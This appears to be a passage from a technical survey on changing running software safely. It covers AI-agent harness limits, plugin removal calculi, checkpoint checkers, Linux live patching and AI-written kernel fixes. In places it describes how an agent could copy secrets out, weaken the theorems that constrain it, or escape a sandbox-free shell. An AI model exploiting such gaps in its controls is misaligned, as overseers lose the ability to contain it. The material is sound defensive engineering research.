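They also don't guarantee secrecy. An agent that can read a password can copy it into a file and push that file to any repository its token lets it write to. If a person lets the agent use a shell without a sandbox, the limits on file and network access no longer hold. The design also doesn't cover timing attacks or attacks that overload the system.

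If an agent works on L3M's own source code, a change that breaks a theorem won't compile, but a change that weakens the theorem itself will. Someone other than the agent therefore has to control the theorems, as with the specification of a live update. Eisenach and colleagues add that this party should check the assumptions each new proof uses.

### What the limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent could do within these limits on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a computer and an instruction and then tests the result. Every configuration used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task, with 75 minutes per attempt. The comparison system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its permission checks switched off.

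| Configuration | Tasks solved within three attempts | Tokens per successful attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% | 7.70 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 6.17 |

The two middle rows compare the same harness with and without the shell. Without it, every tool either has an undo or works only within limits that a token sets in advance. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the agent still solved about two thirds as many tasks. The loss looks larger when counting single attempts, of which 34 succeeded with the shell and 18 without it.

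The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret. Nobody had tuned L3M for efficiency, and it used far more tokens even when it had a shell. Claude Code's shell could also reach the internet, whereas L3M's ran in a sandbox with no network access. A second model that reviewed shell commands made no measurable difference to the success rate.

The experiment provides little evidence that writing tools made the agent more capable. The difference between 27.0% and 24.3% is one task out of 37, although five of the 18 successful attempts without a shell did use programs the agent had written. A benchmark of short, separate tasks may also understate the benefit, because a tool is most useful when the agent uses it again.

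### Removing a component

L3M controls what a new tool can do, but a harness must also be able to remove components. This is difficult when other components have been added since. Shi and colleagues developed a calculus, a formal system for reasoning about programs, in which components can be added and removed while the rest of the system runs. They implemented it in a framework called Cordis, and DeepSeek's harness of replaceable plugins follows the same calculus.

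In the calculus, each effect a component has on its surroundings comes with an inverse. Applying an effect to a state *s* produces a new state *t* and the inverse, a function *g* for which *g*(*t*) = *s*. The inverse only has to work for the state in which the effect happened. For example, if a plugin changes a time limit from 100 seconds to 200, the inverse is "set the limit to 100".

The runtime, the software that loads and runs the components, keeps the inverses. To remove a component, it applies that component's inverses in reverse order. The plugin's author doesn't have to write a separate uninstall routine, which is easy to get wrong. Many plugin systems can't remove components this way. Shi and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-installed extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code contained executable code. Removing any of those 87 means restarting the process that all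 the extensions share.

Components also declare what they need and what they provide. A plugin that saves conversations might need a database, which another plugin provides. The runtime activates the conversation plugin only once the database is available. If an operator removes the database plugin, the runtime deactivates the conversation plugin and lets it finish cleaning up before removing the database. If two plugins need each other, neither will start, but the runtime can detect this from their declarations and report it when they load.

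### When removal order matters

Inverses always work if the runtime removes components in the opposite order from the one in which it loaded them. An operator who wants to remove a faulty plugin can't always wait for that. Suppose plugins A and B both change the time limit, and the operator removes A first:

| Step | Inverse | Time limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 |
| Load A, which sets the limit to 200 | Set it to 100 | 200 |
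| Load B, which sets the limit to 300 | Set it to 200 | 300 |
| Remove A | | 100 |
| Remove B | | 200 |

Both inverses work as intended, but after the operator removes A, B keeps running without the limit it requested. After the operator removes B too, the limit is 200 instead of 100, because B's inverse restores the setting from A.

Suppose plugins A and B each add an entry to a table of web addresses that the program answers. Each entry has its own identifier, and each plugin's inverse deletes only that plugin's entry. The operator can remove either plugin first, and the other's entry stays in place.

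The difference is whether the effects interfere with each other. Write *A*(*s*) for the state after A loads, *B*(*A*(*s*)) for the state after B loads as well, and *g* for A's inverse. If it makes no difference whether *g* or *B* comes first, then

*g*(*B*(*A*(*s*))) = *B*(*g*(*A*(*s*))) = *B*(*s*).

The result is the state the program would have reached if nobody had loaded A. The first step fails for the time limit because setting the limit to 300 and then to 100 leaves it at 100, while the opposite order leaves it at 300.

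Shi and colleagues call two effects independent if any change or inverse of one can run before or after any change or inverse of the other with the same result, and if neither effect influences which inverse the other receives. The time limit also breaks the second condition, because B's inverse would have been "set it to 100" if A had not loaded first. Shi and colleagues proved that the runtime can undo any collection of independent effects in any order and return to the starting state.

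Two states count as "the same" here if no component can tell them apart through the operations available to it, though details such as memory layout may differ. Independence therefore depends partly on what components can observe through an interface. On Unix-like systems, a program that opens a file receives the lowest free number as its handle, so the order in which two components open files affects the numbers they get. The order wouldn't matter if the handles carried no such information.

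Some effects depend on order by design. For example, web servers often pass each request through a chain of components, where one may change the request before the next receives it. Removing one component affects what the later ones receive, so these effects are not independent. The calculus handles such cases by making one component depend on another, which fixes the order in which they load and unload.

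### How far the calculus applies to real plugins

The theorems assume that the provider of a shared resource has proved that its operations are independent. Cordis is written in TypeScript, which can't check such proofs, so its users have to rely on the provider being right. A malicious plugin could also bypass the framework and reach the underlying program directly. Shi and colleagues say that untrusted code needs a separate sandbox. L3M's checks, by contrast, apply to untrusted code.

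The Cordis framework can replace a plugin's code while the program runs. If the new code fails to load, for example because of a syntax error, it restores the old version of every plugin involved in the change. This rollback covers only loading failures, so a plugin that loads normally and then does the wrong thing stays in place until someone notices.

The main practical evidence comes from Koishi, a chatbot framework that has used Cordis for four years and has more than 4,000 community plugins. Its operators routinely remove plugins without restarting, and many plugins depend on plugins by other authors. Shi and colleagues note that this evidence comes from one community using one programming language, with no controlled comparison. Koishi also runs an earlier version of Cordis than the one in their paper.

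### Effects without an inverse

An inverse exists only inside what Shi and colleagues call the system boundary. Something is inside the boundary if the system alone can change it and can restore its earlier state. A temporary file that only the agent can reach is inside, but a file in a shared folder is outside because another program may have read or changed it before the agent tries to restore it.

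A single action can be only partly reversible. When a program opens a network connection, it creates a record that it can later remove by closing the connection, but closing the connection doesn't bring back the data it has sent.

The system can sometimes delay such an effect until the change that caused it is certain to stay. Otherwise it can only compensate for the effect, for example by refunding a payment. The runtime can order compensating actions in reverse, as it does inverses, but the theorem about removing components in any order doesn't apply to them. A customer who has received a refund is not in the same position as one who never paid, so a developer would have to decide which differences are acceptable and prove independence again on that basis.

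### Surviving the loss of the host process

The calculus also assumes that the components and the record of their inverses share one process. If that process crashes, the record disappears just when the operator may need it. Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, set out conditions under which the guarantees survive when each component has its own process:

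- The agent's state between calls to the model is kept outside the model, where any process can read it.
- A permanent record that no single process owns holds the inverses.
- The data needed to recover a component stays with that component's process, so that one recovery doesn't depend on another.
- Every process can work out who provides a given service from the same sequence of announcements.

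A system that meets these conditions and some rules about storing records and delivering messages provably behaves as the calculus requires. The third condition again assumes that components have independent effects.

Jia and colleagues built Logos, a system designed to meet these conditions, and compared it with DeepSeek's harness and with a setup based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They ran 200 simulated tasks on each system and, partway through each task, tried to kill the process that ran the tools. With the DeepSeek V4 Flash model, they succeeded in killing it in 197 tasks on each system.

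| Result | Logos | MCP setup | DeepSeek's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions kept | 197 of 197 | 197 of 197 | 0 of 197 |
| Calls to a tool that was no longer running | 0 | 1,212 | 189 |
| Records lost | 0 | 0 | 1,293 |
| Calls repeated after recovery | 192 | 125 | 314 |

The top row depends on the experiment's rule that the user would give each instruction only once. DeepSeek's harness could reopen after the crash, but because nobody repeated the earlier instructions, Jia and colleagues counted the session as lost. They acknowledge that no system would have lost a session if the user could repeat instructions. The comparison still shows that keeping tools and records in one process exposes both to the same crash.

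Logos repeated 192 calls, which was harmless because the tools acted only on a simulated world that the restart had reset. Repeating a real payment could charge someone twice. Logos therefore needs such calls to carry an identifier that prevents a second charge, or to be delayed or compensated for. Moving the components into separate processes does not change the system boundary.

### Changing course in the middle of a task

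An agent can also change what it will do next without changing any code. It may save a checkpoint, fork its work to try two alternatives, restore an earlier checkpoint, or merge two lines of work. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls these execution edits. They resemble live updates in that a new plan has to continue from a situation the old plan created.

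The main example is an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for a single purchase, and authorizes payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier. The restored files contain no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may request approval again or pay the second supplier as well.

Zheng and colleagues prevent this with a record that the agent cannot edit and that a restore doesn't rewind. When the agent requests an edit, a trusted checker uses the record to work out what may safely happen next:

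1. It lists the different results the task could have after the edit, and every order of tool calls that would lead to each of them.
2. It removes the orders that break the school's policy.
3. It removes any order that passes through a point where some result still looks possible but no longer has a permitted way to finish.
4. It repeats the third step until there is nothing more to remove.

If no orders remain, the checker rejects the edit and produces a proof that it cannot be carried out safely. Otherwise, the remaining orders become the rules for the agent's later calls.

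The third step matters because two plans can each be safe but incompatible. Suppose a company normally approves a software release and then deploys it, but in an emergency staff deploy first and file a report afterwards. The policy allows both procedures but forbids approving a release after its deployment. If the agent deploys first, it can no longer complete the normal procedure, so the checker removes the emergency order. The emergency result then has no permitted order, so the next pass removes the normal order too. The checker therefore rejects an edit that tries to keep both options open.

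An edit can also be unsafe because it removes something. If the task requires the agent to keep both laptop suppliers available, the checker rejects an edit that drops one unless the school has already agreed, even if everything left in the plan obeys the policy.

Zheng and colleagues proved that the checker accepts an edit exactly when some safe set of rules exists, and that it returns the most permissive such set. Gupta and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide the validity of every live update. The two results are consistent because the runtime reduces the task to a finite list of tool calls and their possible orders before the checker starts, whereas an arbitrary program may never finish.

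They also proved that the record must contain four kinds of information: the plan and its required results, which calls refer to the same real-world action, what the runtime has already authorized, and which rules apply to a call that overlaps with the edit. If any of these is missing, two situations that need opposite answers can look identical. For instance, a restored request to "approve purchase 42" might refer to the approval the school has already given or to a new one, and the wording would be the same in both cases.

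The switch to the new rules happens in a single step, so each tool call is governed entirely by one set of rules. If a call goes through while the checker is still working, the checker has to start again because its result would be out of date. This addresses a question of timing that approval requests usually leave unanswered.

Much of this builds on research into controllers, programs that decide what a machine or a service may do next. Engineers have studied how to replace a controller while it is operating, and how to guarantee that a system never reaches a state from which it can't complete its work. Zheng and colleagues show that their third step is equivalent to a known condition for avoiding such states. In the earlier work, an engineer supplies the old and new specifications, whereas Zheng and colleagues' runtime derives the requirements from the record of the task, so an agent can't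 get a favourable answer by omitting something it has already done.

The guarantee holds only if every tool call goes through the trusted runtime and the record correctly identifies each action. Zheng and colleagues checked the core of the theory in Lean and proved the more general results by hand. In their tests, the checker took less than 54 milliseconds to accept an edit with up to 128 possible results. The checker's work can grow quickly when calls may happen in any order, since six calls have 720 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. The tests covered only the checker, so they don't show how often it would reject edits that working agents need.

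### Limits and correctness

Suppose the agent's TODO program mistakenly skips every subfolder. It passes all three of L3M's checks because it only reads files that the agent may read. It then reports that nothing is left to do, so the agent declares the project finished. Similarly, an agent with permission to edit a shop's payment code could make it charge customers twice without touching anything outside its directory. The calculus behind Cordis could guarantee that the faulty component is removed, but removing it would not refund the customers.

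Limits are easier to prove than correctness because the same limit can apply to every change. Eisenach and colleagues proved that L3M's seal admits only programs that directly use approved functions and constants, and this single proof covers programs that no agent has written yet. To prove that a change is correct, someone has to specify what that particular change should achieve. When an agent invents a tool during a task, the agent may be the only one available to do this, and its specification may contain the same misunderstanding as its code.

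How much a limit on permissions helps also depends on the task. A tool that can only read one directory does little direct damage when it is wrong, though its output may mislead the agent that uses it. An agent that repairs a production service needs permission to change that service, which is where a bad repair does the most harm. Permissions narrow enough to prevent that harm would also prevent the agent from making the repair.

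Testing can provide some of the missing evidence, but Zhou and colleagues point out that passing tests is evidence only about the current software under the conditions tested. If an agent has changed its own tools or instructions, they recommend comparing it with an unchanged copy on new tasks and counting what got worse as well as what improved.

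## Live patching of deployed kernels, and a test of when to switch

Operators apply live patches to millions of Linux servers without proving that the patches are correct. They keep each patch small, switch to it only under certain conditions, and watch the machines afterwards. Live patching a kernel is demanding because every program on the machine depends on it and many threads may be running in it at once.

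### How Ksplice patches a running kernel

Arnold and Kaashoek, in *Ksplice*, presented a system that turns an ordinary source-code patch into a live patch. It works on kernels that nobody prepared for live patching, and it goes through five steps:

1. Ksplice compiles the kernel's source code without the patch and again with it, and compares the machine code of each function. Every function that differs goes into the update.
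2. It compares the unpatched build with the code in the running kernel's memory, byte by byte. If they don't match, perhaps because someone supplied the wrong source code, it abandons the update.
3. It halts every processor at the same moment and runs its safety check on one of them.
4. It examines each thread's stack, the record of function calls that the thread has yet to finish. No thread may be inside a function that the update replaces, or be due to return to one.
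5. If every thread passes, Ksplice writes a jump to the new version at the start of each old function. If any thread fails, it lets the machine continue and tries again after a short delay. After several failures it gives up and reports the problem.

The fourth step is to check activeness safety, which means that no thread is in the middle of running a function that is about to be replaced. The kernel halts for about 0.7 milliseconds, and network connections and open programs survive the halt. An undo command removes the jumps that redirect calls to the new functions, so the old functions run again.

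Ksplice compares machine code because a source change can alter the compiled code of functions that nobody edited. If a programmer changes the type of a function's argument, the compiler may produce different instructions for every function that calls it. Compilers also copy short functions into their callers, so replacing only the original function would leave the old copies in use.

Ksplice also uses the second step to find where things are in memory. In one patch, the new code used a variable called `debug`, and another file contained a different variable with the same name. Ksplice used the running code to determine which address belonged to which variable.

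Some functions can never pass the check, such as `schedule`, which chooses the thread to run next. Sleeping threads wait inside it, so it is always on some thread's stack. Other functions may be in use for a very long time, such as one where a remote-login program waits for data. Oracle, which now owns Ksplice, moves such threads out of the function with the kernel's freezer, a mechanism built for hibernating laptops. The freezer could not freeze an individual thread, so Ksplice first applies a live patch to the freezer.

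### Sixty-four security patches

Arnold and Kaashoek tried Ksplice on the patches for every documented Linux vulnerability from May 2005 to May 2008 that affected 32-bit x86 machines and could do more than make a system unavailable. Ksplice applied 56 of the 64 patches without any new code.

The other eight needed about 17 lines on average, because they affected data that already existed. Seven changed how the kernel sets up a data structure, and one added a field. Structures created before the patch still had the old contents or lacked the new field, so a programmer had to write code called a state transformer to find and correct them. The patch that added a field took 48 lines, and two of the others took one line each.

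An update counted as successful if it applied cleanly and the kernel then passed a stress test. Attacks that had worked against four of the vulnerabilities also failed after the updates. Of the 64 patches, 20 changed a function that the compiler had copied into its callers, so a system that overlooked those copies would have left old code running in those cases.

These results show that live patching can deliver nearly all urgent kernel fixes, but they give little evidence of how often a patch goes wrong on a busy machine after weeks of use. The patches were also short, and 35 of them changed five lines or fewer. Ksplice still relies on a programmer to decide correctly whether each patch alters the meaning of stored data, which Arnold and Kaashoek estimated would take from a few seconds to a few minutes.

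### Moving one task at a time

Red Hat and SUSE released alternatives to Ksplice in 2014, and *An update on live kernel patching* (Edge, 2017) describes how they differed. Red Hat's kpatch stopped the machine and inspected the stacks, as Ksplice did. SUSE's kGraft kept the machine running and left both versions of each patched function in place. It switched each task, the kernel's term for a thread, to the new version when it next entered or left the kernel. A small routine at the start of each patched function sent each task to the right version. Kernel threads never leave the kernel, so developers marked safe points where those threads could switch.

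kpatch switched all tasks to the new code together, which it could do only when none of them was using an affected function. kGraft didn't have to wait for such a moment, but for a while some tasks ran the old code while others ran the new, so both versions had to work with the same shared data.

The developers met that year and agreed on a common base, which became part of Linux in February 2015. They later combined the two methods. The Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* page describes the present system, which also switches tasks one at a time. It first checks the stacks of sleeping tasks and switches each task that has no affected function on its stack. This usually covers most or all tasks. The others switch when they return from the kernel to their own program. A new task starts in the same version as its parent. The transition usually takes a few seconds.

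The two methods give different protection. A task that switches on leaving the kernel is between requests, much like the web server at the top of its loop. The stack check applies activeness safety to a single task and has the same weakness. A task might call one changed function, go to sleep, and later call another. If it switches while asleep, it runs the old version of the first function and the new version of the second. The same mix of versions made the web server count a request twice.

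Patch authors therefore have to work out whether switching at such a moment would do harm. Edge reported in 2017 that they did this by inspection and reasoning. Livepatch then had no general way to handle changes to data structures, and a patch that changed locking rules could easily leave tasks waiting for each other forever. Livepatch also can't replace the functions that carry out the patching, because the redirected code would call itself endlessly.

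### When a task doesn't switch

A transition can last indefinitely if one task never reaches a suitable moment, and no other patch can begin until it ends. Every 15 seconds, the kernel wakes or interrupts the remaining tasks to give them a chance to switch. An administrator can see which tasks are blocking the patch and can cancel it; all tasks then move back to the old code.

The administrator can also force the switch. According to the Linux kernel documentation, they should first record what the blocked tasks are doing and get clearance from the patch's distributor. The distributor has already approved the patch itself, so this clearance is for the timing of the switch. After forcing it, according to the same documentation, the administrator should plan a reboot and apply no more live patches.

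Liu, Vernet and Van Riel (2022), in *Kernel Live Patching at Scale*, reported on several million servers at Meta, where even a low rate of stuck transitions meant many failures. On some machines, a thread spent many seconds cleaning up a file system without sleeping, so the kernel couldn't switch it, and transition failures rose tenfold. The engineers couldn't solve this with a live patch because the thread did sometimes sleep inside the function that needed fixing, and a patch containing the fix failed 100 times as often as usual.

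At Meta, a patch rollout typically takes about a week, although the company can reach all its servers within hours. Software compares machines that have the new patch with machines that run the same kernel and the previous patch. If crashes, errors or failed transitions increase, the software stops the rollout and a person decides what to do.

### A lock taken before the patch

Canonical's *Livepatch 2021-03-24 incident investigation report* (2021) describes a patch that installed successfully and then made programs hang. The patch, for Canonical's Ubuntu version of Linux, fixed a medium-severity flaw in `madvise`, a call that tells the kernel how a program will use memory. On busy machines, a process could already hold a lock, which reserves a resource for one task at a time, when the patch was installed. Locks taken after installation caused no problems, but the patched code mishandled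 locks taken before it, and calls to `madvise` then waited forever.

Canonical had tested the patch on newly installed machines, where no process held the lock at the wrong moment. It then released the patch to its own services and to users of the free tier. Its systems were set up to patch every online machine in a tier within an hour. Canonical withdrew the patch after an hour and a half, before it reached paying customers, but estimated that all active machines in the free tier had already received it.

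The staged rollout therefore protected users in one tier but gave no protection within the other. Canonical decided to release patches gradually within each tier, add long-running machines to its tests, and use live patches only for flaws of high or critical severity.

A stack check would have prevented the failure only if the function that took the lock was still running when the patch arrived. The affected kernel, version 4.4, may not have had such a check. Canonical's *Patch lifecycle* mentions a period of waiting for tasks to switch, but only for later versions.

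### When an operator can withdraw a patch

When an operator disables a patch, Livepatch moves tasks back to the old code one at a time. This is safe if the patch changed only code. After a forced switch, the operator can't remove the patch's code from memory, because a task may still be asleep inside it.

Publishers now usually combine all their fixes for a kernel in one cumulative patch, which replaces the previous one. The Linux kernel documentation's *Atomic Replace & Cumulative Patches* page warns that there is no straightforward way to reverse the replacement once it is complete. An operator can reinstall the older patch, but that may be dangerous if either patch runs extra code during the switch. The kernel runs only the incoming patch's extra code, and an older patch may not contain code to undo what the newer one did.

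Data causes a similar problem. A patch can add a field to existing records by storing it separately in a shadow variable. Once the new code has used that field, the old code may no longer be safe to run. The Linux kernel documentation's *System State Changes* page explains that patch authors can give each such change a number and a version, and that the kernel then refuses to load a patch that doesn't support the changes already made. This prevents an unsafe return to an older patch, but the operator may have to reboot to remove the newer one.

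In Canonical's case, withdrawing the patch from the server did not fix machines that had already hung. Their owners had to reboot them, and the service installed the same patch again unless the owners first deleted it or turned the service off.

### Effects that outlast the switch

A patch can also go wrong when no thread is inside an affected function and no lock is held, because a number the old code calculated may still be in use. *Xkernel* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem for numeric constants in the Linux kernel.

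One such constant, 32 by default, sets how many disk requests the kernel collects before sending them on together. In one test on a hard disk, raising it to 128 made writing 54 times as fast, while a database on a faster drive performed better with a value of 1. Operators would normally have to rebuild the kernel to change the constant, but Xkernel lets them change it while the kernel is running.

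Suppose one function uses the limit to calculate how many more requests will fit, and another later compares that number with the limit. If the limit changes from 32 to 128 in between, the second function compares a number based on the old limit with the new limit. Each function runs entirely in one version, but the result mixes the two versions.

Xkernel prevents this by finding each place where the constant enters the machine's working data and following every later instruction that uses a value derived from it. Chen and colleagues call the instructions from the first use to the last a safe span. A thread may switch to the new constant only when it is outside all safe spans. If all threads must switch together, Xkernel halts the machine once to count the threads inside a span, updates the count as threads enter and leave, and makes the switch when the count reaches zero. If that takes too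 long, Xkernel reports a failure.

Xkernel could change all but one of the 140 constants that Chen and colleagues tested. Half the safe spans had ten instructions or fewer, but the longest had about 8,000. Changing one thread at a time took less than 10 milliseconds in their tests. Changing all threads together took up to 144 milliseconds in a 16-thread experiment where safe moments were rare. The analysis beforehand averaged 18 minutes per constant.

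The method tracks where data flows, but mostly not how an old value affected which branch the program took. It also excludes constants that determine memory layout. Chen and colleagues point out that existing live patching systems don't offer this protection, because the effects of arbitrary code are hard to define. The effects of a constant are much easier to define because it enters the calculation at a few known places.

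Their work also suggests caution about agents that only adjust settings. Chen and colleagues looked at 145 adjustable settings that kernel developers had converted from constants, and found that 20 of these conversions had introduced bugs. Most of the bugs arose because one thread changed a value while another was reading it.

### Fourteen million updates

Linux and Ksplice both rely on checking stacks, so it matters how often that check lets a bad update through. Hayden and colleagues measured this with 25 updates they prepared from successive releases of three servers in practical use, OpenSSH (remote login), vsftpd (file transfer), and ngIRCd (chat).

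The researchers ran each server's ordinary tests and applied an update partway through. They counted each moment just before a function call as a separate update test, which gave 14.2 million tests in all. Most were redundant, because an update has the same effect before and after a call to a function it doesn't change. Removing the duplicates cut the number of tests by 87% to 96%, depending on the program. The remaining tests for OpenSSH alone took about 600 hours of processor time.

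An update test failed if the server gave a wrong result, stopped unexpectedly or took too long. The researchers then worked out which updates each of three timing rules would have allowed. The first rule was activeness safety. The second, con-freeness, blocks an update if old code that still has to run depends on a type that the update changes. The third allowed updates only at points the researchers had chosen by hand, at the top of the loops in which a server waits for connections or commands.

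| Timing rule | Updates allowed | Failures | Failures as a share of updates allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 14,212,988 | 1,872,485 | 13% |
| Con-freeness | 5,131,098 | 49,075 | 1% |
| Activeness safety | 2,949,128 | 495 | 0.02% |
| Points chosen by hand | 11,360 | 0 | 0% |

Without a check, 11,360 updates would have produced about 1,500 failures, so the zero in the last row clearly shows that hand-chosen points help. That count alone doesn't show that they are safer than activeness safety, because at activeness safety's failure rate the same number of updates would have produced only about two failures. A better reason to think they are safer is that the failures happened when related steps ran in different versions.

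The kind of change also mattered. Seven of the 25 updates changed no types or function arguments, and these failed in only 3 of about 3.6 million tests, even with no timing rule. One update to vsftpd, which changed ten functions and one type, failed in almost a quarter of its tests. This helps explain why an imperfect check has worked well for kernel operators, who mostly apply small fixes that don't change the form of the data. A small fix can still fail if it affects locks, as happened with Canonical's faulty patch.

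### How the failures happened

In vsftpd, the function that receives a file originally also sent the client confirmation that the transfer had succeeded. One update moved that step to the function's caller. If the update happened after the caller had started but before the file arrived, the old caller ran with the new receiving function, neither sent the confirmation, and the transfer timed out. Con-freeness allowed an update at that point because no types had changed, but activeness safety blocked it because the caller was running.

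All 495 failures under activeness safety were in OpenSSH, and 380 of them came from one update. The developers had moved one line, which sets up a pointer, to an earlier part of the program. A server updated after it passed the line's new position but before it reached the old one never set up the pointer, and crashed when it tried to use it. Activeness safety would have blocked this in the original program. It did not do so here because the researchers had split up some functions so that the rule would allow at least some useful updates.

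Another update changed the format of a packet that the server sent to the client and later received back. If the server switched to the new code in between, it could not read the old packet. A state transformer could not have fixed this easily, because the packet was on the client's computer.

### Delay and effort

Hand-chosen update points give an operator far fewer opportunities to update, but only one is needed. Most passes through the servers' loops took less than a millisecond, so an update would hardly have been delayed. The longest passes in vsftpd and ngIRCd took less than 10 milliseconds, and the longest in OpenSSH took about three seconds because the test made the server sleep. A large download over a slow connection could delay an update to vsftpd for much longer, but a developer could avoid this by adding another update point inside the download loop.

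Choosing the update points by hand also took the least work. Hayden and colleagues needed one point in ngIRCd, two in vsftpd and three in OpenSSH. All three rules required them to move the body of each main loop into its own function, and finding those loops also showed them where to put the update points.

Activeness safety at first blocked all 25 updates, because each one changed `main`, the function that starts the program and stays on the stack until it ends. The researchers avoided this by treating the startup code as separate functions. Con-freeness blocked some harmless updates to OpenSSH because its analysis overestimated the set of functions the program might call, and finding the reason for a blocked update sometimes took considerable effort.

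Hayden and colleagues judged the effort from experience rather than timing it, and they had built the updating system they tested. The servers were single-threaded, and the tests exercised about 45% of the lines in OpenSSH and 60% in the other two servers. They used only tests that both versions should pass, so they didn't check features that an update added or removed. A multithreaded program might be harder to update at hand-chosen points, because every thread has to reach a safe point before they can switch together.

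### The case for restarting instead

A restart avoids most of these problems. Patel (2025), in *Mythbusting the scope of Livepatch protection*, argues on Canonical's behalf that live patching should supplement regular reboots, not replace them. A reboot clears leaked memory and other faults that build up while a machine runs, and Patel calls it the safest way to undo a live patch. Many fixes need a restart anyway. For example, a live kernel patch can't repair the standard library that nearly every program uses, and running programs keep using the old library until they restart.

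Patel also argues that it would be impractical to live-patch 90% to 95% of vulnerabilities, and that trying could make machines hang. Canonical sells live patching, so it has a commercial reason to defend its narrower coverage. But his advice is consistent with the 2021 incident and with Edge's account of live patching as a stopgap until the next planned outage.

The main argument against relying on restarts is the delay. Leitao and Liu (2023) reported in *Livepatch Visibility at Scale* that installing a new kernel on all their machines took more than 45 days, because operators had to move work off each machine first. If attackers already know about a flaw, waiting several weeks may be riskier than applying a small live patch.

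Another reason to avoid full updates is that some systems must then repeat lengthy safety checks. For the small computers that control parts of a car, this can take months. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to patch these computers instead. Each patch lists the tasks it applies to, and every other task keeps using the old code. Each task also has spare time reserved for a patch, so that the patch doesn't make it miss its deadline. Engineers have less to check again because the patch can affect only the tasks on its list. The researchers tested the method on an evaluation board, but it has not been through safety certification.

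Restarting is a better default than live patching for most changes that AI agents make to production services. A new process runs each request entirely in the new version, and an operator who has kept the old release can go back to it. Live patching is worth its extra risk when waiting is dangerous and the change is small, but the operator should still schedule a restart.

Restarting still doesn't protect anything outside the process, such as a converted database or tokens that other programs hold, so an agent has to choose when to switch and have a way to restore the data.

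### The gap between an agent's turns

A language-model agent works in a loop, much as a server does. The model writes a reply, the harness carries out any tool calls in it, and the results go back to the model for the next turn. The gap between turns looks like a natural point to update the harness. This is an inference from the work on servers and kernels, none of which involved AI agents.

The comparison suits the harness's own code, because once all the tool calls have returned, none of the functions that ran them is still active. The kernel's developers recommend switching a looping thread at a similar point, where it holds no locks and all its data is in a well-defined state. For an agent, this would mean that no tool call is still running in the background, no child agent is about to report back, and no approval request is pending.

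But a server at the top of its loop has finished a request, while an agent between turns is often in the middle of a task. Its conversation may contain a plan based on the old tools, or results in a format that the new tools don't accept, much like the packet that OpenSSH couldn't read after its update. A finished task would be the equivalent of a finished request, so updating between tasks is probably safer than updating between turns.

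Waiting that long may be impractical if a task takes days. Hayden and colleagues' results suggest a compromise. A harness change that keeps the tools' names, arguments and output formats the same could take effect between turns, while one that alters any of them would wait for the task to end. If the change can't wait, the operator could stop the task and restart it with the new tools, provided its earlier actions are safe to repeat.

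Before an agent changes another program, the gate has to check the state of that program, for example by confirming that no database conversion is in progress. The gap between the agent's turns doesn't indicate when to make the change, because a web service under repair may be handling thousands of requests while the agent waits for its model's next reply.

Researchers could test the comparison the way Hayden and colleagues tested servers. They could take tasks that an agent completes with both the old and the new harness, apply the update at a different gap in each run, and count the failures. Because a model may act differently each time, they would need to repeat every run and compare the failures with those of agents whose harness didn't change.

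## Experiments on whether AI-written fixes are correct

Even when running software switches to an agent's code at the right moment, that code may contain mistakes. How much a gate has to check depends partly on how often agents write correct fixes. The Linux kernel is a demanding test of this, and the results are convenient to check because researchers can compare an agent's patch with the one that kernel developers eventually accepted.

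### Eighty hard kernel crashes

Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tried thirteen ways of writing patches with language models on 80 kernel crashes. The crashes came from syzbot, Google's automated service for finding kernel bugs, and in every case the first fix by a human developer had needed revision. Two models judged whether each AI-written patch removed the same underlying fault as the accepted fix, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed. Six of the thirteen results were:

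| Method | Patches that edited at least one right file | Crashes fixed | Crashes partly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer, a repair system built for the kernel | 61% | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Codex 5.6 agent | 64% | 4 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Claude Fable 5 agent | 62% | 3 of 80 | 19 of 80 |
| A single prompt | 65% | 2 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Researchers supplied the right files | 100% | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
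| Researchers supplied the right files and functions | 95% | 2 of 80 | 4 of 80 |

No method fixed more than 6% of the crashes, and the top few are too close to rank. The two runs with extra help show that a model can have the right location for a change and still fail to write a correct fix. Those runs used a different method from the agents, so they don't show that the help did harm.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to rules that kernel code must follow, such as the order in which it takes locks, but that nobody has written down in a form a computer can check. A crash can also appear far from its cause. One crash occurred in the code that reads file system mount options, but the fault was in how the kernel combined the results from its security modules.

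The 80-crash test concentrated on difficult bugs, so its 6% figure is not a general success rate. The fixes for these bugs had gone through more than one version, which only about a fifth of kernel fixes do. Some of the bugs may have been easier than this suggests, because *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai, Alghythee and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common reason for revising a kernel patch was a problem with its written description, slightly ahead of incorrect code. More importantly, the agents in the test could not build the kernel and try their patches.

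### When the agent can run the kernel

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), Huang, Mathai and colleagues gave agents a tool that builds the patched kernel and replays the crash. They used 534 syzbot crashes without selecting for difficult fixes. With a budget of $5.60 per bug, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, and about 20% of its patches had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix.

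The share of correct patches lies somewhere between those two numbers. A patch can stop a crash by skipping the code that crashed, so 74% is too high. A patch can also be right without resembling the developers' version, so 20% is too low. The gap is wide, but tests with another model, Gemini 3 Pro, suggest how much of the higher number to trust:

| What the agent had | Crashes stopped | Patches matching the developers' fix |
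|---|---|---|
| The crash report and the source code | 58.1% | 15.0% |
| The same, plus the tool for trying patches | 75.0% | 15.3% |
| The same, plus the tool and the names of the right files | 69.4% | 17.2% |

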